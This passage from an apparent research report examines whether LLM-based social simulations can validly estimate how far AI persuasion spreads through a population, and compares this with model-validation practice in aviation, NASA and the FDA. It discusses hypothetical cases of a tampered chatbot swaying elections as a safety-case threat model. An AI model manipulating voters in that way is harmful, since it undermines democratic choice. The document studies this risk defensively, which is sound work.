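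Olejnik and colleagues simulated campaigns to raise trust in Russia, raise support for eating insects, and lower trust in public institutions. Beliefs moved in the intended direction by 0.13, 0.13 and 0.34 points more than in the runs without a campaign. Each difference was statistically significant, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the movement within the simulation. The size of the movement depends partly on an update rate set by the researchers. When a simulated civilian sees a relevant post, a language model judges how persuasive it is, and the program multiplies this judgement by the update rate and several other numbers, including the civilian's trust in the source. Doubling the update rate would roughly double each change of belief, and no human data determine what the rate should be. Olejnik and colleagues state that their results do not estimate real-world persuasion.

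A researcher could improve on this by setting the update rate so that simulated civilians respond to a message about as strongly as participants in an experiment do. That would base the first link on evidence, but the rate at which civilians pass the message on would still be an assumption.

*Belief Cascades* comes closest to estimating R, because its analysis separates posts an agent saw directly from a persuader from posts relayed by another agent. The study covered 55 policy statements and four language models in 4,400 runs. With two opposing persuaders, each direct exposure was associated with a shift of 0.0025 to 0.0069 towards that persuader. Relayed posts mostly had a much smaller association or none, but for one persuader and one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the association was as large as for direct posts. With a single persuader, both associations were close to zero. Calculating R from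 these figures would also require knowing how many posts each convinced agent passes on and what shift counts as being convinced.

The shape of the network also changed the outcome. With one persuader, between 22% and 52% of agents in the densest network moved clearly towards the persuader's position, depending on the language model, compared with 69% to 83% in the sparser ones. When a second persuader argued the opposite, the first did better in the densest network than in the sparser ones. A developer who ran only one of these set-ups could report that close-knit communities resist persuasion or that they are especially open to it, depending on which one they ran.

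Liu and colleagues surveyed 204 volunteers, built an agent from each one's answers, and compared how the volunteers and agents reacted to the same 30 posts. The two groups did not differ significantly in likes or comments. Humans shared slightly more, by 0.8 shares per post, and this difference was only just significant. The match was fairly good overall, but the difference was in sharing, which spread depends on, and the test covered reactions to a fixed set of posts rather than chains of sharing. In the full simulation, false news did not spread faster than true news, although earlier research on human networks had found that it does. In one unmoderated run with GPT-4o, 50 false posts received two shares in total. The agents may have been more suspicious of false claims than people are. A developer who took a value of R from that run would conclude that false beliefs hardly spread.

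Larger populations do not solve this problem. In *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents*, Guan, He and colleagues (2025) simulated how opinions spread through a network of one billion agents. To reduce the computation, they trained a small, fast model to imitate a language model's decisions, and checked that its results resembled the language model's. They ran the simulation five times, randomly varying which influential agents spoke up, and the results differed by less than a hundredth of a percent, so chance plays almost no part in the outcome. But the billion agents share 10,000 profiles and one way of deciding, and if real people decide differently, every run has the same error.

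### From changed minds to harm

Even a correct count of persuaded people is not an estimate of harm, because people do not always act on their opinions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions after a chat with an AI. The chat raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. However, the versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the researchers found no significant correlation between the two effects. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already had.

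This is a problem for any spread estimate that counts converts, because a campaign might convert hardly anybody and still do harm by getting people who already agree with it to act. A simulation that tracks only beliefs would miss that harm. The petition results also come from people who were paid to take part, and signing a petition takes little effort. Nobody has an equivalent figure for joining a riot, and an experiment that tried to persuade people to join one would be unethical.

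Suppose one in ten persuaded people switches their vote from one candidate to the other. With R at 0.90, the 100,000 people from the earlier example produce 10,000 switches. Each switch narrows the lead by two votes, so 10,000 switches can overturn a lead of just under 20,000. With R at 0.95, the switches can overturn a lead of almost 40,000. A lead of 30,000 could therefore be overturned only at the higher value of R, and a lead of 3 million at neither. The developer has to assume something about the size of the lead to say how much harm the AI model would do, even though the lead doesn't depend on the model.

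The result also depends on what would have happened without the chatbot. Control groups in these trials mostly discuss a nonpolitical topic or watch an unrelated video, but a voter who never talks to a persuasive chatbot will still come across advertisements and canvassers. Google DeepMind's threshold for manipulation refers to harm beyond what would occur without generative AI. If a campaign replaced its videos with chatbots and reached the same people, the relevant effect on the immigration question tested by Chen and colleagues would be the difference between chatbot and video, about 7 percentage points instead of 20.

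## How well do social simulations match real people?

Language models can now predict the results of many experiments on people fairly well, including results published after the models were trained. They are much worse at reproducing what happens when people influence each other, and estimates of how far persuasion spreads depend on getting this right.

### Three different tests

Validation means checking a model's output against observations of the real thing it represents. A researcher who has simulated a persuasion campaign could run three kinds of test:

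1. In an individual test, the researcher compares the answers and reactions of simulated people with those of real ones, for instance how far a message moves a voter's opinion.
2. In an interaction test, the researcher checks whether simulated people influence each other as real people do, for instance how often they pass a message on and whose opinions sway them.
3. In a collective test, the researcher compares the overall outcome, such as the number of people who end up believing a rumour, with an outcome that somebody has observed.

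Most of the encouraging evidence comes from tests of individuals, but a spread estimate is a claim about a collective outcome. *Bias Cascade* (Zheng, Yao et al., 2026) proved that a simulation can match every individual's behaviour and still get the collective outcome backwards. In its example, two people each choose 0 or 1 at random, then choose again. The first person always repeats their choice. If the second person can't see that choice, they repeat their own, and the two agree half the time. If the second person can see it, a human copies it, so the pair always agrees, while a simulated person does the opposite, so the pair never agrees. In both cases each person chooses 1 half the time in each round, and a researcher who looked at one person at a time would find no difference between the humans and the simulation.

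In the same way, simulated voters could change their minds as often as real voters but in response to different people. A rumour would then take a different path and might reach far more or far fewer people.

A simulation can also match a collective outcome for the wrong reasons. Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026), in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, distinguish reproducing a pattern from explaining it. They quote the philosopher Carl Craver's example of two sticks marked with logarithmic scales, which give the right answer to a multiplication but don't work the way most people multiply. Similarly, a simulation could match the spread of last year's rumour even if its agents spread it differently from real people. Zhao and colleagues argue that such a simulation can't be used to test what would happen under other conditions. That seriously limits its value in a safety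 case, where the developer wants to compare a society that has the new AI model with the same society without it.

### How researchers have validated their simulations

In *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) reviewed 35 studies that put language models into agent-based models. They searched a database of academic papers in March 2025 and followed up the references. They kept only studies that aimed to reproduce human social behaviour and had several agents that influenced each other. Eight of the 35 looked at how something spreads through a network.

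The main evidence was subjective in 22 of the studies, and 15 offered no other kind. Often the researchers asked people, or another language model, whether the agents seemed believable. Others noted that their results resembled a well-known social pattern, such as the formation of echo chambers. Larooij and Törnberg object that language models have been trained on the research describing these patterns, so a simulation may repeat what sociologists have published.

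About half of the studies objectively compared their simulations with outside evidence, which Larooij and Törnberg count as progress over older agent-based models. But several compared features that mattered little to the question they were studying. If a simulation is supposed to show how a platform's algorithm affects its users, showing that the simulated posts read like real ones does little to validate it. The researchers would have to compare how simulated and real users share posts, respond to what they see, or form connections.

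Most of the studies also reported only one run, although language models give different answers each time. Cost is part of the reason. Larooij and Törnberg estimate that a run with 100 agents cost about $5 with the cheapest OpenAI model of June 2025, so testing every combination of ten values for each of two settings, ten times each, would have cost $5,000. That is expensive for a sociologist but not for an AI company, so a developer could hardly cite cost as a reason to report only one run.

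Larooij and Törnberg conclude that language models may make the old problem of validating agent-based models worse. Simulations that use language models lack the transparency of explicit rules, and so far they don't have the empirical support that would make up for it. Larooij and Törnberg see more promise in using these simulations early in research, to explore ideas.

One person classified all 35 studies in the review, and much of the literature is newer. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, judged 21 studies from 2023 to 2025 somewhat more favourably. Of these, 14 compared their results with some evidence about real people, and 20 varied at least part of the set-up to see whether the results held. However, Wu and colleagues chose studies from leading conferences and highly cited papers, so their sample was probably better than the field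 as a whole.

### Predicting answers and experimental results

The best results come from tests that simulate individual people. In 2024 Park and colleagues interviewed 1,000 people and built a simulated version of each. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (Proma, Druckman and colleagues, 2026) reports that these agents reproduced people's answers almost as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

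A spread estimate depends on how people respond to a message, so it needs more than static answers. In *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) tested whether GPT-4 could predict such responses, using 70 survey experiments with representative American samples and a total of 119,330 participants and 469 measured effects. They had GPT-4 play the participants, compared its answers across the experimental conditions, and checked the resulting effects against the real ones. An earlier version of the study, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues' *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, reported a correlation of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation remained high for experiments that were not public before GPT-4's training ended, so the model was not just remembering results. GPT-4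 did about as well as pooled human forecasts.

A high correlation means that GPT-4 mostly put the effects in the right order. But its predicted effects were around twice as large as the real ones, as Steve Bickley, an economist at the Queensland University of Technology, points out in a commentary.

An error of this kind can grow when a simulation is used to estimate spread. Suppose simulated people were twice as easy for their friends to persuade as real people are. If R, the number of others each persuaded person persuades, were really 0.45, it would be 0.90 in the simulation. Starting from 10,000 persuaded people, the simulation would give a total of 100,000 instead of about 18,000. A developer who knew about the error could correct it by halving R. But the factor of two comes from people reading survey materials, and nobody knows whether it also applies to friends talking to each other.

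Cui and colleagues used GPT-4 to repeat 154 psychology experiments. *The AI interviewer* reports that they reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on another. There would be an interaction, for example, if an argument worked only when it came from a friend.

The most up-to-date test is in economics. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave language models the published plans of studies and asked them to forecast the results. The test used only studies whose findings came out after each model's training, so the models are unlikely to have memorized the results. GPT-6 Astra answered 862 questions about 21 papers, with a median error of 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for a simple guess based on the average effect in the other papers. This shows that language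 models can predict a good deal about how people respond to interventions. It doesn't show whether they can simulate those responses, because Vivalt asked for forecasts directly and did not have the models play the participants.

### Changing one person's mind

Tests on persuasion itself have more mixed results. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) compared simulated and real targets of persuasion in conversations with several turns. An ordinary language model's final beliefs differed from a real person's by 0.145 on average, while those of another real person with the same initial beliefs differed by 0.151, so the model did about as well as a human stand-in. This is a lower bar than it sounds, because people vary, and a guess close to the average will often be nearer to a given person than another individual is. A language model acting as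 judge gave the simulated target only 65 out of 100 for human-like behaviour, compared with 80 for real people. A more elaborate target, which updated a network of related beliefs by the rules of probability, scored 81 with an error of 0.143, so a target can evidently seem much more human while predicting people's beliefs hardly any better.

Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, tested eight language models on arguments from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to challenge it, and mark the replies that changed their mind. The study used 3,016 pairs of replies, in which one reply had changed the poster's mind and the other had not. The models played the original poster and judged each reply separately. They were right 54% to 59% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

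The systematic errors are more worrying than the low score. Anybody would find it hard to guess how one stranger reacted to one argument, but systematic errors don't cancel out in a large population. Replies that introduced new material were more likely to persuade real people but less likely to persuade the models. The models also agreed with each other much more than with humans, so a developer can't expect to remove the error by averaging several of them.

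The models differed in how easily they were persuaded. Half of the replies had changed the real poster's mind, but Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about 80% of the replies and GLM-4.7 about a third. A developer could make a simulated population more than twice as persuadable just by switching models.

### When simulated people influence each other

Proma and colleagues came closer to testing interaction by repeating an experiment in which people rated a political statement, saw other people's ratings, and could then change their own. They built simulated versions of 341 participants from demographic details and personality scores, and showed each simulation the ratings the real person had seen.

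For 10 of the 12 language models, the simulated participants' initial ratings differed significantly from those of real people. The simulated participants also conformed too much. Among real people, the correlation between the change in someone's rating and the distance to the ratings they saw was about 0.32. It was higher for 11 of the 12 models, and averaged 0.47 among the six that did not reason before answering. The models were better at predicting whom people would choose to follow. All 12 were fairly small or old by late-2026 standards, and they had much less information about each person than Park's agents had, so a simulation with better models and more information might match people more closely.

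Conformity would make beliefs spread too easily in a simulation, but another bias would make false ones die out too soon. According to *LLM-Agent-based Social Simulation for Attitude Diffusion* (2026), Chuang and colleagues found that language-model agents tend to converge on accurate information, whatever persona they have been given. Which bias is stronger probably depends on the topic and the language model. A developer therefore can't assume that a simulation overstates the danger and treat its result as an upper limit.

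Simulated people also differ too little from each other. Wu and colleagues describe language models as acting like an "average persona", because their training rewards common responses over rare ones. In a simulation of a game where players try to guess two thirds of the average guess, the agents reproduced the most popular human guesses but made far too few of the others. Nine of the 21 studies that Wu and colleagues reviewed checked how much their agents varied, and most of those nine found less variation than among humans. More detailed personas don't necessarily help, because, as Larooij and Törnberg note, language models often exaggerate stereotypes about a social group when given a description of it.

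Missing variation can change the outcome completely. Everybody in Granovetter's crowd of 100 ends up acting because their thresholds run from 0 to 99. If a simulation gave all 100 people the correct average threshold of about 50, it would wrongly predict that nobody acts, because nobody would go first. Persuasion campaigns may well depend on unusual people too, such as the few who believe a claim immediately and tell everybody they know.

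### Reproducing collective outcomes

Zheng and colleagues tested collective effects directly. They turned 30 classic social science experiments into simulations, ran each under two or more conditions, and checked whether the difference between conditions went in the same direction as in the human study. Their score is the share of results in the right direction minus the share in the wrong direction, so a model that is wrong as often as it is right scores 0.

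The best of eight models, GLM-5.3, scored 0.453. It got the direction of the effect right 66% of the time, got it wrong 21% of the time, and found no effect in the remaining cases. When Zheng and colleagues described the experiments to GLM-5.3 and asked which way the effect would go, it scored 0.847. Some of that gap may come from the model having memorized the results, since the studies are well known. But giving the simulated participants GLM-5.3's own prediction at the start did not significantly improve the simulation.

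The results varied greatly by subject. The eight models averaged 0.533 on markets, reputation and labour, but 0.011 on networks, communication and collective intelligence, the group of experiments closest to persuasion campaigns. In that group, the simulations therefore got the direction of an effect wrong about as often as they got it right. These results cover only direction, and a spread estimate also needs the size of the effect.

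GLM-5.3's overall score also varied with the wording of the instruction to play its role, ranging from 0.220 to 0.593 across paraphrases. Doubling the number of agents made no significant difference. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) warns that collective outcomes may reflect such arbitrary choices, and calls for systematic checks before anyone draws scientific conclusions from them. These checks would be especially important in a safety case, because a developer could try several phrasings and report only the most reassuring result.

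*Rethinking Social Simulation in Open-Population Systems* reports a more encouraging result from comparing its simulator with real discussions on online platforms. At each step, the simulator predicts how many people will post, picks them from a pool of users, and generates their posts, without tracking each person's beliefs over time. Averaged over five language models, the gap between the simulated and real mix of opinions was 35% smaller than with the best earlier method, even though the earlier method was given the actual participants.

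This is a real test of collective behavior on a relevant subject, but the gain depended on drawing participants from a pool of users specific to the event. When the researchers used an outside pool instead, one language model went from 9% better than the earlier method to 66% worse. A developer simulating a future campaign can't know who will join the discussion, so their results may be closer to the worse figure.

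### Is this good enough for policy?

Li and Tao argue that researchers need to make social simulations more reliable and easier to interpret before anyone treats the results as scientific or "policy-facing" evidence. They argue that much of what happens in a society comes from its environment, such as the algorithm that decides which posts people see, the moderation rules, or the way votes are counted. The same people can produce very different outcomes under different rules. If a company's safeguard works by showing a suspicious post to fewer users, a simulation in which agents only send each other messages can't represent it properly. Li and Tao add that researchers who present a few selected runs can easily overlook how unstable their results are.

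Wu and colleagues are more permissive, but they would still limit what researchers claim. If simulated people match real people on average but vary too little, Wu and colleagues would accept conclusions about broad collective patterns but distrust precise numbers and the paths of individuals. If even the average is wrong, they doubt the simulation is much use for understanding real societies. By this standard, a developer might be able to claim that early corrections limit a rumour more than late ones, but would need much stronger validation to claim that a campaign would reach fewer than 50,000 people.

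Defenders reply that social simulation already works in some cases and is improving. In Stanford HAI's article *Social Science Moves In Silico*, the researcher Jacy Reese Anthis says that rough methods have produced promising results and that another year of work could bring substantial improvements. Some evidence supports this optimism. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. Its predictions then matched the distribution of human answers in unseen studies 26% better than before the training. Newer models also tended to forecast better in Vivalt's study, although the differences between them were not always statistically significant.

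Both sides can be right because they are mostly discussing different tests. The measured improvements are largely in predicting how individuals respond, while Li and Tao's objections concern interactions and collective outcomes. In results that Zheng and colleagues published in November 2026, recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-6 Luna, still scored close to zero on networks and communication. The sceptics therefore currently have the better case on spread estimates. That could change quickly, but a developer would have to show improvement on collective tests, not just better survey predictions.

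### The missing reference case

Nobody can yet run the most important collective test for persuasion by frontier AI. There is no observed case in which such a system changed a population's beliefs and researchers recorded how many people it reached, how many it persuaded, and how many others those people then persuaded.

Researchers can test simulations against substitutes for AI persuasion, such as rumours on social media, past influence operations or ordinary election campaigns. A simulation that correctly predicted how several rumours spread would deserve more trust than an untested one. But its developer would still have to assume that a belief acquired in a long private conversation with a chatbot spreads like a rumour seen in a post. The belief might spread less, because people can't repeat most of the chatbot's arguments, or more, because a chatbot can give each person in a group of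 friends a different reason for the same conclusion, and the friends may then reinforce each other's belief.

The available records would not show much of how people are persuaded. *Rethinking Social Simulation* points out that platforms observe people only when they act, so there is no data to compare with a simulated person's beliefs between posts. For example, a voter who is persuaded in a private chat and then mentions it to a colleague over lunch leaves no public record.

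Past events also have a drawback as tests, because a language model's training data may include their outcomes. Wu and colleagues warn that a model can often identify the event it is simulating even after researchers have removed the names. A fair test would therefore need an event that happened after the model's training, and preferably a prediction published beforehand.

Even a well-documented AI campaign would provide only one outcome and no control group. If the belief it promoted was already spreading, researchers would have to estimate how much of the change the AI had caused, and might well need another simulation to do so.

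## How do other safety-critical fields treat evidence from models?

Regulators of aircraft, cars, medical devices and drugs accept evidence from computer models, and NASA relies on it for spacecraft, but all of them attach conditions. They ask how well a model has matched reality, and some also ask how much depends on its result. An AI developer could hold a spread estimate to the same conditions, although most of them would be hard to meet with today's social simulations.

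### Aircraft structures

Before an airliner can carry passengers in the United States, its manufacturer has to show that the structure can bear the highest loads expected in service without harmful permanent bending, and "ultimate" loads, normally one and a half times as high, without breaking. The manufacturer can show this by loading real wings or by calculation. Section 25.307 of the federal aviation rules allows calculation only for the kinds of structure for which "experience has shown this method to be reliable" (as reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Proof of structure*, February 2026). The manufacturer has to test all other kinds.

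Safety-critical fields routinely use calculation as evidence. The Federal Aviation Administration's *Proof of Structure* (2014), a circular on how to comply with its rules, says that testing alone is impractical in most cases and that much of the evidence is expected to come from analysis. For complex modern structures, however, it accepts computer methods only when full-scale tests have validated them.

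How much new testing an aircraft structure needs depends on how far its design departs from earlier ones. If an aircraft gets heavier and some parts get thicker, but the materials and layout stay the same, the original tests may be enough. Changing the spacing between wing ribs may require some additional tests. A structure counts as new if analysis and earlier tests do not adequately predict its behaviour, and it then normally needs strength tests up to ultimate load.

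By this standard, every spread estimate for a frontier AI model concerns a new structure, because nobody has an earlier result for a whole population. If researchers recorded a real AI campaign and a simulation reproduced it, a developer could argue that its next model was only a small variation. This would be harder to show for an AI model than for a wing, since even two versions of GPT-4o differed in persuasiveness by more than a third.

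When a test result does not match the calculation, the FAA requires the manufacturer to find out why, even if the structure held. This rule would already be useful to AI developers. Suppose a simulation predicts that a chatbot will shift opinions by 10 points, and a trial finds a shift of 4. The trial is reassuring about the chatbot but is a reason to distrust the simulation's other predictions.

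### Driverless cars

In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless vehicles. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must make a safety case and may use virtual test environments they have validated. UN News (2026) reports that virtual testing tools must meet "strict credibility criteria". The UN already had guidelines on this subject, and GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2024) lists a July 2024 proposal to make them binding. The UN's regulation on driver assistance (published on EUR-Lex) also has an annex on the credibility of a "virtual toolchain", the programs that together simulate a car and its surroundings.

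Carmakers need simulation because the most dangerous situations are rare. They can simulate thousands of variations of a child running into the road, stage a few of them on a track with a dummy, and compare where the real and simulated cars stop. If the stopping points match, carmakers have some reason to trust the simulated results for the variations they never staged.

The UN requires other evidence alongside virtual tests. A proposal for a companion regulation, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), combines them with track tests, real-world driving and monitoring after release, so an error in the simulation can be caught at several stages. For persuasion, trials with volunteers can serve the same purpose as track tests, but only for single conversations. No equivalent test exists for a whole society, so monitoring after release is the main check on estimates of how persuasion spreads.

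### Spacecraft

NASA's position is closer to an AI developer's. Makers of commercial aircraft can reduce risk through many hours of test flights, but NASA's systems are often one of a kind and expensive to test in operation, according to its handbook on models and simulations (NASA, 2026). NASA therefore depends on models more than most industries do.

The handbook accompanies NASA-STD-7009B, the current edition of the standard, which requires teams to validate their models and record the range of conditions that the validation covers (NASA, 2024). Teams then assess each model factor by factor, including the quality of the data behind it, whether the program does what its design specifies, and how well its results match reality. They separately assess each use of the model, including how uncertain the results are and whether small changes to the inputs alter them.

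Teams score each factor from 0 to 4 and can show the scores side by side in a chart. Separate scores prevent a strength in one area from hiding a weakness in another. For example, the billion-agent simulation by Guan and colleagues would score poorly on validation, no matter how closely its runs agreed.

A score of 4 for validation requires a comparison with the actual system in operation. A spacecraft that will fly only once therefore cannot score above 3 before its flight, and neither could a spread estimate for an unreleased AI model. NASA's rules allow low scores, and the programme's managers and a separate technical authority decide whether a score is acceptable for the decision at hand. A developer could likewise disclose a weak validation score in a safety case, and the reviewer would decide whether the argument was strong enough despite it.

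The handbook also warns that when a model agrees with faulty comparison data, nobody has a reason to look for the error, which creates a false sense of security. This could easily happen with persuasion. The historical record omits undiscovered campaigns, which may include some of the most successful, and the language-model agents in a simulation may abandon false beliefs too readily. The record and the simulation could therefore both wrongly suggest that campaigns rarely spread far.

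For models that use AI, NASA wants validation data that are independent of the training data. It notes that AI companies often keep their training data private, even when they publish the model, and that this may make an evaluation "difficult or impossible". Most populations simulated with language models have this problem.

### Medical devices and drugs

Medical regulators have the most developed method for deciding how much validation is enough, which comes from V&V 40, a 2018 standard by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) built on it in *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023). A company first defines the context of use, which is the specific question the model helps to answer and the part its output plays in the decision. The model's credibility is judged only for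 that use.

*Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions*, a presentation by the FDA scientist Pathmanathan (2024), explains the method. The company starts with a specific question about the real world, such as whether a device will resist fatigue fracture under the worst loads it is likely to meet. "Is the device safe?" is too broad. The company then assesses the model risk, which is the possibility that the model leads to a wrong decision that harms someone. The higher the risk, the more rigorous the evidence should be. In a laboratory test, the company might choose between testing one sample, several samples or a statistically meaningful number. It should justify its plan before collecting the evidence and judge afterwards whether the results are good enough.

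Pathmanathan notes that V&V 40 implicitly assumes that companies can run well-controlled laboratory tests. In its version, the FDA also recognises other types of evidence, such as a model's ability to reproduce known behaviour that nobody built into it. Such evidence is weaker for a population simulated with language models than for a model of blood flow, because the language models may just be repeating published research.

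A language-model population would mostly fall outside the 2023 guidance, which covers models built on physics, known mechanisms or other first principles. The FDA's *M15 General Principles for Model-Informed Drug Development* (June 2026) is broader. It adapts concepts from V&V 40 to drugs, and its list of methods includes agent-based models and AI. Mondaq's *FDA proposes framework to assess AI model output credibility* describes a similar assessment for AI models, which the FDA had already proposed in a January 2025 draft. The approach therefore appears not to require a model built from physics equations.

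Under the 2026 guidance, a company rates the model's influence and the consequence of a wrong decision as low, medium or high. Influence is the weight of the model's results compared with the other evidence, and it is generally high if the model is the only source. The consequence rating depends on how severe the harm would be and how likely it is to follow. Together, the two ratings give the model risk. The FDA encourages companies to test any model against independent data, and says this can be essential for some uses.

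### One spread estimate, two uses

Suppose a developer is about to release a chatbot and worries that an intruder could secretly make it favour one candidate. The developer wants to know whether this would change fewer than 50,000 votes at the next national election. In the developer's simulation, the chatbot changes 5,000 votes directly, and each persuaded person persuades 0.45 others on average (the number called R earlier). The total is 5,000 / (1 − 0.45), or about 9,000 votes. These numbers are invented.

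In the first use, the model's influence is high because this estimate is the only evidence for releasing the chatbot to everybody. The consequence of a wrong decision is also high, since the chatbot could change the result of an election and nobody would be watching for it. The gap between the estimate of 9,000 votes and the limit of 50,000 offers little protection. If real people were twice as easy as the simulated ones for both the chatbot and their friends to persuade, the chatbot would change 10,000 votes directly and R would be 0.90, giving a total of 100,000 votes, twice the limit.

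In the second use, the developer first runs trials with volunteers and finds that the chatbot would change 10,000 votes directly if everybody had access. It uses this figure instead of the simulated one. It then releases the chatbot to a random 5% of users, monitors it for tampering, and surveys these users and their friends. An intruder could now change only about 500 votes directly. With R at 0.45 the total would be about 900, and with R at 0.90 it would be 5,000, a tenth of the 50,000 limit. The total would reach the limit only if R were 0.99.

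| | Only ground for full release | One input to a limited release |
|---|---|---|
| What the simulation supplies | Every number, from the first conversation to the total | Only R |
| Influence of the simulation | High | Medium overall, but high for the value of R |
| Consequence of a wrong decision | High | Medium |
| What validation has to show | The simulated total is accurate | R is clearly below 0.99 |
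| Suitable validation | Comparison with several independent, well-recorded AI campaigns, with the pass mark set in advance | Comparison of how often real and simulated people pass on political messages and persuade each other, plus runs with a wide range of values for R |

The FDA does not prescribe specific tests for each level of risk, so the last row is only one reasonable way to apply its logic. Still, the columns differ greatly, because nobody has the data that the first use requires, while a well-funded developer could run the study for the second.

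A developer should not get a lower rating by adding evidence about something other than what the simulation is used to estimate. The trials do not measure R, so the simulation remains the only source for it however many volunteers take part. Most of the improvement in the second use comes from the limit on users, which makes a mistake less harmful and lets the developer use the simulation to answer an easier question.

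Monitoring offers only limited protection, because people who have already changed their minds can keep persuading their friends after the developer has fixed the chatbot. A limited release would also do little against a propagandist who gets early access and posts the chatbot's output on social media, where anyone can read it. The developer would need to assess that threat separately, much as the FDA recommends a separate table for each question that a model is used to answer.

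The developer also has to repeat the assessment before giving everybody access. With 10,000 votes changed directly, the total would pass 50,000 if R exceeded 0.80, so the simulation would have to be more accurate than before. By then, though, the surveys from the limited release might have provided some real data on R.

### What persuasion lacks

Engineers can often trust a model in conditions that nobody has tested, because they know why it works. Metal follows the same physical laws in a new wing as in an old one. Researchers have no comparable laws for how people change their minds, and the way people respond to persuasion may change over time. Voters who have learned that chatbots can be biased may discount what a chatbot tells them, and a simulation based on last year's trials would not reflect this.

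Engineers can also repeat their tests. A manufacturer can build a second wing and load it until it breaks, whereas a researcher cannot rerun an election without the chatbot. After an accident, investigators can examine the wreckage and check whether the calculations should have predicted the failure. A successful persuasion campaign may leave no comparable evidence, because it may look like an ordinary change in public opinion.

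Other safety-critical fields also use models of systems that are hard to predict or test. The FDA accepts models of how diseases progress, even though biology is much less predictable than metal, and NASA often has to manage without repeated tests of the complete system. But drug companies can check their models against clinical trials, and NASA can use prototypes and test stands. Persuasion researchers have no comparable way to check what happens after a conversation, and an estimate of how persuasion spreads needs that evidence.

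Researchers have begun to draw on other fields to work out how to evaluate agent-based models before anyone uses them to make policy. One example is *[In]Credible Models* (2024), by researchers at Malmö University in Sweden. Better evaluation methods would help, but they cannot make up for missing observations.

### Should frontier AI adopt these methods?

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), safety engineers at the University of York, a centre of research on safety assurance, argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI researchers have borrowed the idea of a safety case without most of the practice. They mainly criticise papers by Clymer and colleagues and by Buhl and colleagues, which justify safety cases for AI partly by pointing to industries such as nuclear power and aviation. They argue that this justification fails unless AI researchers also adopt those industries' methods. This goes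 a little too far, since writing out claims and evidence could help a reviewer even without those methods.

Feakins and colleagues' more important objection is that safety cases for frontier AI mostly rely on tests of a finished model, arguing that it is safe to release because the tests found no dangerous behaviour. In aviation, an engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and testing is only one of many steps. Feakins and colleagues want developers to identify hazards early, try to remove them, reduce those that remain, and keep a record of all this until the system goes out of use. They acknowledge that Buhl and colleagues briefly discuss such steps.

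They also criticise a published template for a cyber safety case because it attaches evidence directly to a claim without a warrant, meaning an argument that connects the two. A safety case that placed a spread estimate directly under the claim "this model cannot sway an election" would have the same fault.

In 2025, Habli and other researchers in the York group published an alternative called the BIG argument, short for balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced safety case considers safety alongside other ethical concerns, such as privacy and fairness. An integrated one connects the technical evidence with the social setting where people use the system. A grounded one follows established safety practice, for instance by matching the effort to the risk. The approach suits persuasion well because the harm depends as much on the society as on the model.

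It would also change what a simulation is for. During development, a developer could simulate a population with and without a limit on the length and speed of the chatbot's messages, then test the more promising design on volunteers. A simulation used only to help choose between two designs needs less validation than one used to justify a release.

People in the AI field reply that frontier models are too different from aircraft engines for the old methods to work. An engineer decides how strong a wing should be, but a developer often learns how persuasive a model is only by testing it after training. Feakins and colleagues partly agree. They expect many quantitative methods from safety engineering to work poorly on systems as unpredictable as frontier AI, and they doubt that anyone could mathematically prove such a system safe. Their worked example covers weapons of mass destruction and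 deceptive AI, but not persuasion. They also describe safety assurance as dealing with physical, environmental and, increasingly, some psychological harm, so the field has little experience with damage to a political system.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt rejects safety cases themselves. Feakins and colleagues report that he thinks they harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a proper safety case collects evidence throughout development, and that his complaint applies to cases written at the end to confirm a decision.

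For spread estimates, the York group is right about the procedures. A developer can define the context of use, match the validation to the stakes and report the weak factors separately, however unpredictable the AI model is. But following these procedures does not give the developer the record of successful predictions that allows an aircraft manufacturer to skip a test. AI developers would have to build that record by publishing spread estimates before each release and checking them afterwards.

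## Can a spread estimate support a claim, or only supply context?

A spread estimate can support a claim in a safety case if the developer has validated the simulation for that claim. Without that validation, the estimate can serve as context only if the argument is just as strong without it. A developer may be tempted to present it as context anyway, because context seems to need no defence.

### Evidence and context in Goal Structuring Notation

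Safety engineers often draw their arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a system of shapes and arrows that originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) sets out the rules. A rectangle contains a claim, which GSN calls a goal. A circle below it, called a solution, refers to evidence that supports the claim. Context sits to the side and sets the scope, for instance by specifying which election or chatbot version the claim is about. A developer can also attach an assumption, a statement the developer openly leaves unsupported.

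The working group tells authors not to present supporting information for a claim as context. In its example, an author claims that a system has a failure rate below one in a million per year and attaches a fault tree, an analysis of how the system could fail, as context. The fault tree is the reason to believe the number, so it should be attached as a solution. A developer would make the same mistake by claiming that a campaign would change fewer than 50,000 votes and attaching a simulation as context.

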